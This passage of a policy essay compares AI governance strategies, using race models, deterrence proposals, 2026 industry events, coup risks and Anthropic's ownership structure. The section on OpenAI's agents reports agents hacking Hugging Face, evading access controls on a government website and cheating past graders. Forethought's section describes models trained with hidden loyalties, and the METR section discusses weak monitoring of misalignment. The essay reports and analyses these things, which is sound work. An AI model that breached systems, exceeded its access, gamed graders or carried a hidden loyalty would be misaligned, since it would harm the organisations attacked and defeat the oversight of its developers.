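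Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections would reduce the problem. This is a good answer if governments would attack each other's projects even without a doctrine of early sabotage, but if they would otherwise have waited, the doctrine adds a new way for them to start a war by mistake.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that deterrence also needs a suitable trigger, a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI's David Abecassis objects that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years and say governments could choose an earlier trigger.

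Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks the rules would be much less clear than those of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja see some value in vagueness. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down the US power grid. But a blackout is obvious, while a company could move gradually from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them, and even its own staff might disagree about when the change had occurred.

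A government might also ignore the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it abandons it or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting the programme would be expensive and slow, and that pressing on despite repeated warnings would reveal hostile intentions. Threats could therefore delay a determined state, but to deter one, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the programme, which brings them closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

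*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that MAIM would never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Taken literally, this is too strong, because any game with a finite number of players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random. However, the equilibrium could still involve frequent sabotage, which would be bad in itself.

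Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience is much less provocative than sabotage. It would be enough if AGI changed the military balance slowly, but not if one country's superintelligence could overwhelm every defence.

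### Adding an international body that controls compute

A 2026 extension of MAIM would move most frontier chips into a few secure sites under an international organisation. Only the organisation could do AI research above a set level of compute. Member states would use its models for approved purposes, on chips it tracked, and would share the technologies that AI produced.

The organisation could punish a violation by restricting access to its best models, then to all its advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing power. Members would also have a separate off switch, which perhaps 30% of them acting together could use. As a last resort, a single state could attack a data centre, which is why the data centres would be in remote places.

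The off switch has a different purpose from Bostrom's. In his example, two-thirds of the countries must agree, because he wants to protect investors without giving any one country a veto. A 30% threshold makes it hard for a majority to shield a dangerous project, but in an organisation of 40 members, 12 could shut down everyone's compute, or threaten to do so to win concessions.

Most countries would gain from this arrangement, especially if the organisation divided compute according to population and need, but the United States would have to give up control of far more compute than any other country. The organisation would take its early structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, which had a strong executive that a parliamentary assembly could dismiss. France proposed that community in May 1950, and its institutions were working by August 1952. But the United States supported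 it from outside and did not have to hand over its own industry.

European countries could start a smaller coalition and then put pressure on the rest. France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, would announce roughly what kinds of AI development they would not tolerate outside a cooperative system, even from allies. Their responses could escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The warning would achieve little unless Washington believed that France might risk war with its most powerful ally over a training run. Even then, Washington might disperse and fortify its data centres, making the threat harder to carry out.

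## Whether competition erodes safety

Much of the case for state control, and for a treaty, depends on the claim that developers take less care when they race each other. Thierer thinks nearly the opposite, that rivals expose each other's mistakes. Researchers have tried to settle the question with mathematical models, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence to compare with the models.

### A simple model of the race

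*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

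A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it has to consider what the follower would do.

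1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D.
2. If the follower overtakes by the smallest possible margin, its expected payoff is about s − D.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s.
4. The follower therefore lets the leader win as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which means that s is at most D/e.

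The leader can maintain a safety level of s = D/e, or total safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the lead over the runner-up.

A lead of 0.2 means that the follower would have to give up a fifth of all possible precautions to catch up with an equally careful leader. With that lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. Nobody knows how to measure a real lead or real enmity on these scales, so these figures are not forecasts.

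The paper also has formulas for teams that know less about each other. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
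| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In each row, danger rises with the number of teams, at either level of enmity. When capabilities are public, this happens because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The average gap between the top two is a third of the full capability range with two teams, but a sixth with five. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that learns it is barely ahead has a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

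### Companies, a national project and a joint project

The leader's safety depends on its lead, D, divided by the enmity, e, so a policy that doubles both leaves the leader's safety unchanged. This matters when choosing between light regulation and state control.

Under light regulation, the leading company may be only just ahead, but it probably doesn't see a rival company's success as a catastrophe. If its lead is 0.05 and enmity is 0.25, it can maintain a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the government instead merges the companies into a national project, that project might lead a hostile foreign one by 0.2. With enmity of 1 between the two governments, the chance of disaster would still be 80%, because the lead and enmity would both be four times as high.

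The national project would be safer if the government could keep enmity low, perhaps by sharing the benefits as Aschenbrenner proposes. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would give a 60% chance of disaster.

In the model, a joint project that included every serious contender would have no rivals, so it would choose total safety and the chance of disaster would be zero. That estimate is unrealistically low because the model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. MIRI's researchers think nobody yet knows how to do that at any speed. A joint project that left out one capable country would still be in a race.

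A treaty could reduce the danger without merging teams, by requiring each team to take more precautions than it would choose alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements for the most dangerous races. But teams would be strongly tempted to cheat. If two teams promised total safety, the one trailing by 0.2 could secretly lower its safety level to just under 0.8 and win. With enmity of 1, its expected payoff would rise from 0 to about 0.8.

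### What the model leaves out

Real developers differ from these teams in several ways. Customers may pay more for a reliable product, so some precautions help a company compete. Companies can respond to each other instead of choosing once, and coming second in the AI market is usually worth something. The model also leaves out everyone who isn't on a team. *Racing to the precipice* sets the value of a disaster at zero for every team, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets as an assumption that disaster affects all firms equally. A company that expected to escape the worst of a disaster would take even less care.

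Racing can also reduce safety without anyone deciding to skip a precaution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time to study AI at each level of capability. Competition also draws people, and AI systems that could help with research, away from safety work.

### Rivals that can respond to each other

A firm may have more reason to slow down if doing so leads its rival to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

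When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The outcome then depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster strikes once the firms have outrun safety research. Lasting restraint is impossible if the hazard is below 0.5, and permanent racing is impossible if it is above 1. The example sets the hazard at 0.9, where both firms would prefer mutual restraint. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its expected profits,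 which is enough to keep both firms racing.

The firms in this model compare the risk with their own profits, so a risk that is "low" for them could still be intolerable to everyone else. Making companies pay for more of the harm would move them towards the range in which restraint is possible.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the precipice* seems to contradict this with its finding that teams are safest when they know nothing. But its teams choose only once and cannot react to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risks. AI companies follow each other's work and change their plans all the time, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

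Some models are more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be, because each expects the other to go ahead and so faces the same danger whether or not it races. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that rival states would cut alignment work to the bare minimum. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country that loses a safe race gives up only the winner's advantage, so if that advantage is small, a disaster is much worse than losing. This disagreement resembles the one over the Manhattan Trap, which is about how much a country gains by winning alone.

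### How much faster companies might race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning the market, but the company bears only part of the extra risk it creates. Under a common rule, all the companies adopt the pace that is best for them as a group.

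| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule produces a near-halt even though it serves only the companies' own interests. Under the rule, each company would accept a month's delay if it lowered the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company would need a reduction of 8.3 points, because slowing down alone also reduces its chance of winning.

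Gan presents these numbers as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that result. Some of competition's large effect therefore comes from the assumptions. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. That is still a big improvement, but competition for the market explains less of it.

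A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies adopted the common-rule pace, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If every company instead raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, they would all race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With a common rule as well, it would fall to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, to do nothing to slow the race.

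Supporters of light regulation might like one result in Gan's paper. If every company published all its discoveries at once, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, even without one. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would benefit too. Anyone who supports American leadership over China would object to helping those rivals.

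### An experiment with people

The models assume that developers calculate their interests, but people under pressure may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

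The researchers predicted that players would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. They found no significant evidence for either prediction. In unplanned analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

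This supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but it doesn't show that competition causes carelessness. Every player had an opponent, so the results don't show how players would have behaved alone. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike a disaster that hits everyone.

### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Another team had noticed similar behaviour a month earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were also running without the kind of safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products.

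The problem was much wider. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. By mid-October OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. It had often taken months to discover or disclose them.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI system that graded its work marked some of the responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded its agents for cheating that the graders missed.

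OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and tests, and extended its monitoring to all of that work. It could presumably have done both earlier if it had accepted slower progress, so the incidents are consistent with the race model. But they are not strong evidence for it, because a company with no competitors could also have had poor monitoring or made a bad decision on a night shift.

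### Signs that competition matters

The companies' own policies are better evidence. A version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. Both companies stated in advance that a rival's carelessness might affect their own precautions, as the race model predicts.

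OpenAI's behaviour in September also fits this pattern. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The essay appeared three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fortune reports that OpenAI's tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company later repeated Pachocki's warning when it published new rules for disclosing incidents.

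Anthropic has had lapses too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi, lists several from the company's August 2026 report on its own risks, including training on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed part of that report in October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's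 monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

METR's explanation is worrying because the models' abilities will not stay limited. If precautions do little to keep the risk low today, the risk will rise as the models improve unless the companies also get better at controlling them. However, METR did not try to establish why the precautions were weak. Racing between companies is one possible reason, and another is that alignment is difficult for everyone.

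### Signs of restraint

The simplest race model does not easily explain why companies sometimes hold back. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and asked them to use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, so the concern was not just marketing. Anthropic gave up some sales by waiting. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

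Delaying a release sets a company back less than delaying research, because it can keep developing the next model in the meantime. OpenAI nevertheless paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on the latest models it meant to release. The newsletter thezvi quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that a larger training run was still on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

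A pause like this counts against the claim that companies ignore any danger they share with their rivals. It fits better with *Racing to the precipice*, in which a leader can give up some of its lead for safety, and two weeks is not much to give up. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's model even better, because OpenAI slowed down when the danger to its own business became obvious.

Rivals have also cooperated a little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed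 an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. That may be part of the executives' motive, but their position also makes sense if they are sincere. In an essay published by OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that the company would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that he believed broader intervention was necessary. A company in Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate range would also want broader intervention, because it would prefer that everyone slowed down but would lose by slowing down first.

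### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to do less research looks a lot like a cartel, which competition law exists to prevent. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

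Similar public statements by several executives are not the same as a secret deal, and the suit may well fail, but it could still make companies more nervous about talking to each other. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

Existing antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation. Under Justice Department guidance, some joint research ventures and standard-setting efforts get a "rule of reason" test, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. The White House Accord's regular meetings on standards may also raise antitrust concerns, even though its commitments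 do not cover speed.

Competition law makes it harder for companies under light regulation to slow down together. A limit set by Congress or by an international treaty would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other.

### How the best strategy depends on alignment and time

Racing is much less dangerous if alignment turns out to be easy, and governments have more options if AGI is decades away. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* uses these two unknowns to compare three strategies:

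- **Cooperative development** uses national and international rules to give trustworthy developers an advantage. Many aligned AI systems would then help to defend against dangerous ones.
- **Strategic advantage** means that the United States, perhaps with allies, takes over its AI companies in law or in practice and races to a dominant position.
- **Global moratorium** slows or stops development above a certain level of capability, mainly through control of chips and computing power.

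The first is closest to a well-regulated market, the second to state control and the third to a treaty like MIRI's. The time here is how long it takes to build AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, which is close to AGI. The table summarises which strategy does best.

| Time left | Easy alignment | Moderately hard alignment | Very hard alignment |
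|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development, less clearly |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Global moratorium |
| Less than 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or global moratorium | Global moratorium |
| A year or two | Perhaps a global moratorium | Perhaps a global moratorium | Global moratorium |

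If alignment is easy, the ranking reverses twice as the available time shrinks. Given decades, countries can build institutions gradually and have little reason to accept the dangers of a race. With less than five years, they have too little time to agree on rules and would be strongly tempted to break them, so a dominant power might be the best protection against misuse. With only a year or two, even AI that does what its developers want could cause more disruption than societies can absorb, and a moratorium becomes more attractive again.

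When time is short, a moratorium also overtakes strategic advantage in the ranking as alignment gets harder, because winning is worthless if the winner can't control the AI, as in the Manhattan Trap. *Racing to the precipice* adds that the more work alignment takes, the more time a team can save by skipping it, which makes the race more dangerous just when precautions matter most.

These rankings rest on judgement, not calculation. They assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference between them. Someone who expects a national project to start a war should rank strategic advantage lower in every box. The analysis also rates a moratorium as the hardest of the three to achieve, so the strategy it recommends for the worst situations is the one governments are least likely to adopt.

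Recent forecasts of early AGI point towards the lower rows of the table, but nobody knows which column applies, and METR's review suggests that even the companies' own evidence cannot show which one does. This uncertainty favours a strategy that governments can change later. A government that began with cooperative development could gradually tighten its rules into a moratorium, but after years of racing for dominance it would find it much harder to persuade its rivals to stop with it.

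## Who ends up with the power

A project that kept its AI under control could still do great harm if its leaders used the AI to take over a country, or refused to give up the power it gave them. Light regulation could leave that power with the head of a company, state control with a president or party leader, and a treaty with an international body or its strongest members. Forethought, a British nonprofit that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, has done much of the research on how leaders might use AI to seize or keep power.

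### How AI could help a small group seize power

In an AI-enabled coup, a few people take power by relying on AI for work that once needed many supporters. They might be army officers, company executives or elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own office.

Rulers normally need other people's cooperation. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Drones and robots run by AI would obey such an order unless their developers had trained them to refuse illegal ones. The danger is greatest under state control, because a government already commands the army and could install its own model there. A company could replace its own staff with AI, including those who might expose a plot, but it would still have to defeat the army or get its AI into it. Private ownership is not a reliable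 safeguard, since a government can pressure a company, as Hegseth did with Anthropic.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. Someone with access to training might teach a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person. Thousands of copies could by then be working in ministries, banks and military headquarters. Light regulation gives company insiders a good opportunity, since few rules let outsiders inspect how a company trained its model. A state project would probably be better guarded, but its secrecy would keep out independent auditors, and one corrupted model could compromise the whole government. With several developers, each could check the others' models for tampering.

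Forethought's third concern is that a few people might have exclusive access to the best models. They could use them to plan a coup or break into military computers while everyone else relied on older AI. The gap could widen quickly. If AI made one company's research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. A single national project would make exclusive access normal, because no domestic rival would have anything similar. A halt would stop the gap from opening, but anyone who secretly broke it would gain a bigger advantage than in a race, since everyone else would have stopped.

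| What a plotter needs | Light regulation | State control | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in place of soldiers and officials | Harder, unless the army buys the company's AI | Easiest | Slower under a halt, though existing AI remains |
| A hidden loyalty in a widely used model | Easiest for company insiders | Harder to plant, but worse if it succeeds | Depends on who inspects the training |
| Sole access to the best models | Possible if one company pulls ahead | Easiest | Hard under a halt, but built into a joint laboratory |

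Plotters would also risk losing power to the AI. They would have to trust it with weapons and authority, and would have few loyal people to monitor it. A coup could therefore lead to an unintended loss of control over the AI.

Governments can make such coups harder by requiring military AI to obey the law instead of a named leader, letting auditors search for hidden loyalties, and giving courts and legislatures access to the same models as the executive. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a centralised project could enforce some of these rules, but a president could ignore it if AI had replaced the officials who would normally carry out the board's decisions.

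### How the first AGI project could become a world government

A project might gain enormous power without any plot, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The argument has four steps:

1. Developers learn how to align AGI, and the first project to build it has to choose whose instructions the system will follow. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence.
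3. Before anyone can catch up or step in, the project becomes strong enough to dominate every other state. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals without bloodshed.
4. The board then decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing the model's weights, but nobody could make it do so.

The third step would fail if slow progress gave competitors time to catch up, or if the project depended on outsiders for chips or factories. Forethought accepts that nobody knows how fast, lasting or concentrated the growth in AI capabilities would be, but thinks the scenario is plausible enough to plan for.

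A private company is the least likely builder to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it and take it over. No one within the country has comparable power over a national project, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got the model's weights. A coalition of countries would be even harder to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong opponents outside.

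Forethought nevertheless prefers a government-led project to a private one, mainly because companies have no experience of governing political power. A private AGI would by default obey the chief executive or the company's governing bodies, and a chief executive who had AGI might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders, a tiny part of society. Democratic governments have more legitimacy and have at least been tested.

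This comparison assumes that the builder becomes a world government. Some builders are more likely to become one than others, so the comparison does not settle which is safer overall. Suppose a private project had a 2% chance of becoming a world government, and three-quarters of such outcomes were dictatorships. The risk of dictatorship by this route would be 1.5%. If a coalition had a 10% chance and a fifth of such outcomes were dictatorships, its risk would be 2%, so the private project would be slightly safer.

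Forethought has a good answer to this objection. It expects a government to step in before a private company becomes that powerful, so the real choice may be between a planned state project and one improvised in a crisis. But officials could also intervene without taking over, for example by making the leading company share its models with competitors.

The note claims only that the world-government scenario counts in favour of a government-led project. Forethought published it as work in progress and does not currently plan to pursue it further.

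### A coalition and its strongest member

A single government could turn authoritarian, so Forethought would rather have several governments share control of the project. It favours a coalition of democracies over a body open to every country, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up that much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

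Forethought also argues, less convincingly, that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people matters much more than moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion. Its reason is that the first step multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, and the second only by about ten. But the second step would bring in billions of people and the first only 100 million, so anyone who thinks each person's exclusion matters equally would consider the second step more important.

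Each country in the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. Fixed shares would prevent a country from gaining votes by creating millions of digital citizens, but they could become very unfair as populations changed. If the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia divided votes by population, the United States would have a little under a third. The other members could then outvote it, but it could still seize the coalition's data centres if they were on American soil.

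Forethought wants the arrangement to last for a set number of years, after which the members would have to negotiate a new one, as Intelsat's members did. But Intelsat's members could not use a satellite network to overpower anyone who insisted on the deadline. A coalition with superintelligence would be under much less pressure to renegotiate on time, or to honor the benefits and guarantees of sovereignty it had promised to countries outside it.

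MIRI's treaty would instead concentrate control of the rules in the United States and China. Neither would gain a superintelligence, so their power would fall far short of world domination, but if they agreed with each other, they could use that control to protect their own position. Smaller countries would have little say.

### One AGI project or several

A country can also limit the power of any one AGI project by having more than one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI efforts, which would probably require heavy US government involvement.

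Merging the Western developers would end the race between them, but the effect on the race with China is hard to predict. Pooled chips might speed up American progress, a longer lead would reduce the pressure to hurry, and a single project would give spies fewer targets. However, Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might respond by speeding up its own work, and that bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could slow the American project.

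A single project might bring these gains, but its leaders would control the country's only frontier models. Customers, officials and researchers who distrusted them would have no domestic alternative. Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guess, according to Forethought's summary of the paper, that it would be bad because of this concentration of power. They would prefer people to work on improving whichever arrangement emerges instead of pushing for a single project.

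The two Forethought papers are compatible, since a government could direct several projects, but their advice tends toward different policies. *AGI and World Government* discusses who should be in charge if one project gets far ahead, whereas keeping several projects is meant to prevent that, and does so only if they stay at similar levels of capability. If AI research sped up tenfold, the leading company out of five might soon be as dominant as a single national project, with much weaker public oversight.

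Keeping the projects close together prevents any one of them from dominating, but it also makes an accident more likely, at least unless a common rule limits how fast they can all go. In *Racing to the precipice*, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

Several companies may also be a poor check on their own government. If every company needs official consent to release a model, as Conner thinks American companies now do, a president could pressure all of them at once. Independent courts and published criteria for approval would make this harder.

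### Who controls Anthropic

Under light regulation, a company's own rules may be the main limit on its leaders. Anthropic calls its rules "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The shares began trading on 19 November, when the company was worth about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

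| Holder | Votes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Generally has no vote on other shareholder matters |
| The seven co-founders, through one shared company | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Lose this vote if fewer than three founders remain in the shared company for 90 days |
| Owners of ordinary shares, including the public | The other 49.9% | Cannot outvote the founders' special share |
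| Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None on their special class of shares, except where the law requires it | Shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| Other employees | On a few limited matters | No financial rights from their voting shares |

The trust exists to keep Anthropic's public mission from giving way to profit. It earns nothing from its one special share, which does not expire. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

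The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. On paper, it has a majority on the board, with four of the seven seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The trust may not fully control one of its four seats, however. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the seventh director, who could break a tie, can join the board or be removed only with the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee. In a serious dispute, the trust could therefore count on three directors it had chosen, the founders could elect three others, and neither side could choose the seventh alone.

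The founders' power also has limits. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the group's special share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot reach a majority, Lichtenberg explains, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. But the number needed for a majority would fall as founders left. With only three remaining, two people could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote.

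The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Together they own about 10%, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all did so, they would own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote. Bostrom's Open Global Investment relies partly on widely held shares to spread influence over AGI, but a company can sell shares to the public and give the buyers almost no control, as Anthropic has done.

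Nobody outside the company elects the trustees either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the structure before the share sale, notes that trustees choose their successors and that the agreement governing the trust was not public. The company's certificate of incorporation contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust, so any such power would have to be in that agreement. In late October the trust had four members and one empty seat. Eleven people, counting the founders, therefore held the decisive votes in a company that might build AGI. Power is still less concentrated there than at SpaceX, where it rests with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

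Earlier attempts to put a mission above investors have gone badly. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that compares AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker whose independent board fell out with its owner, Unilever. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

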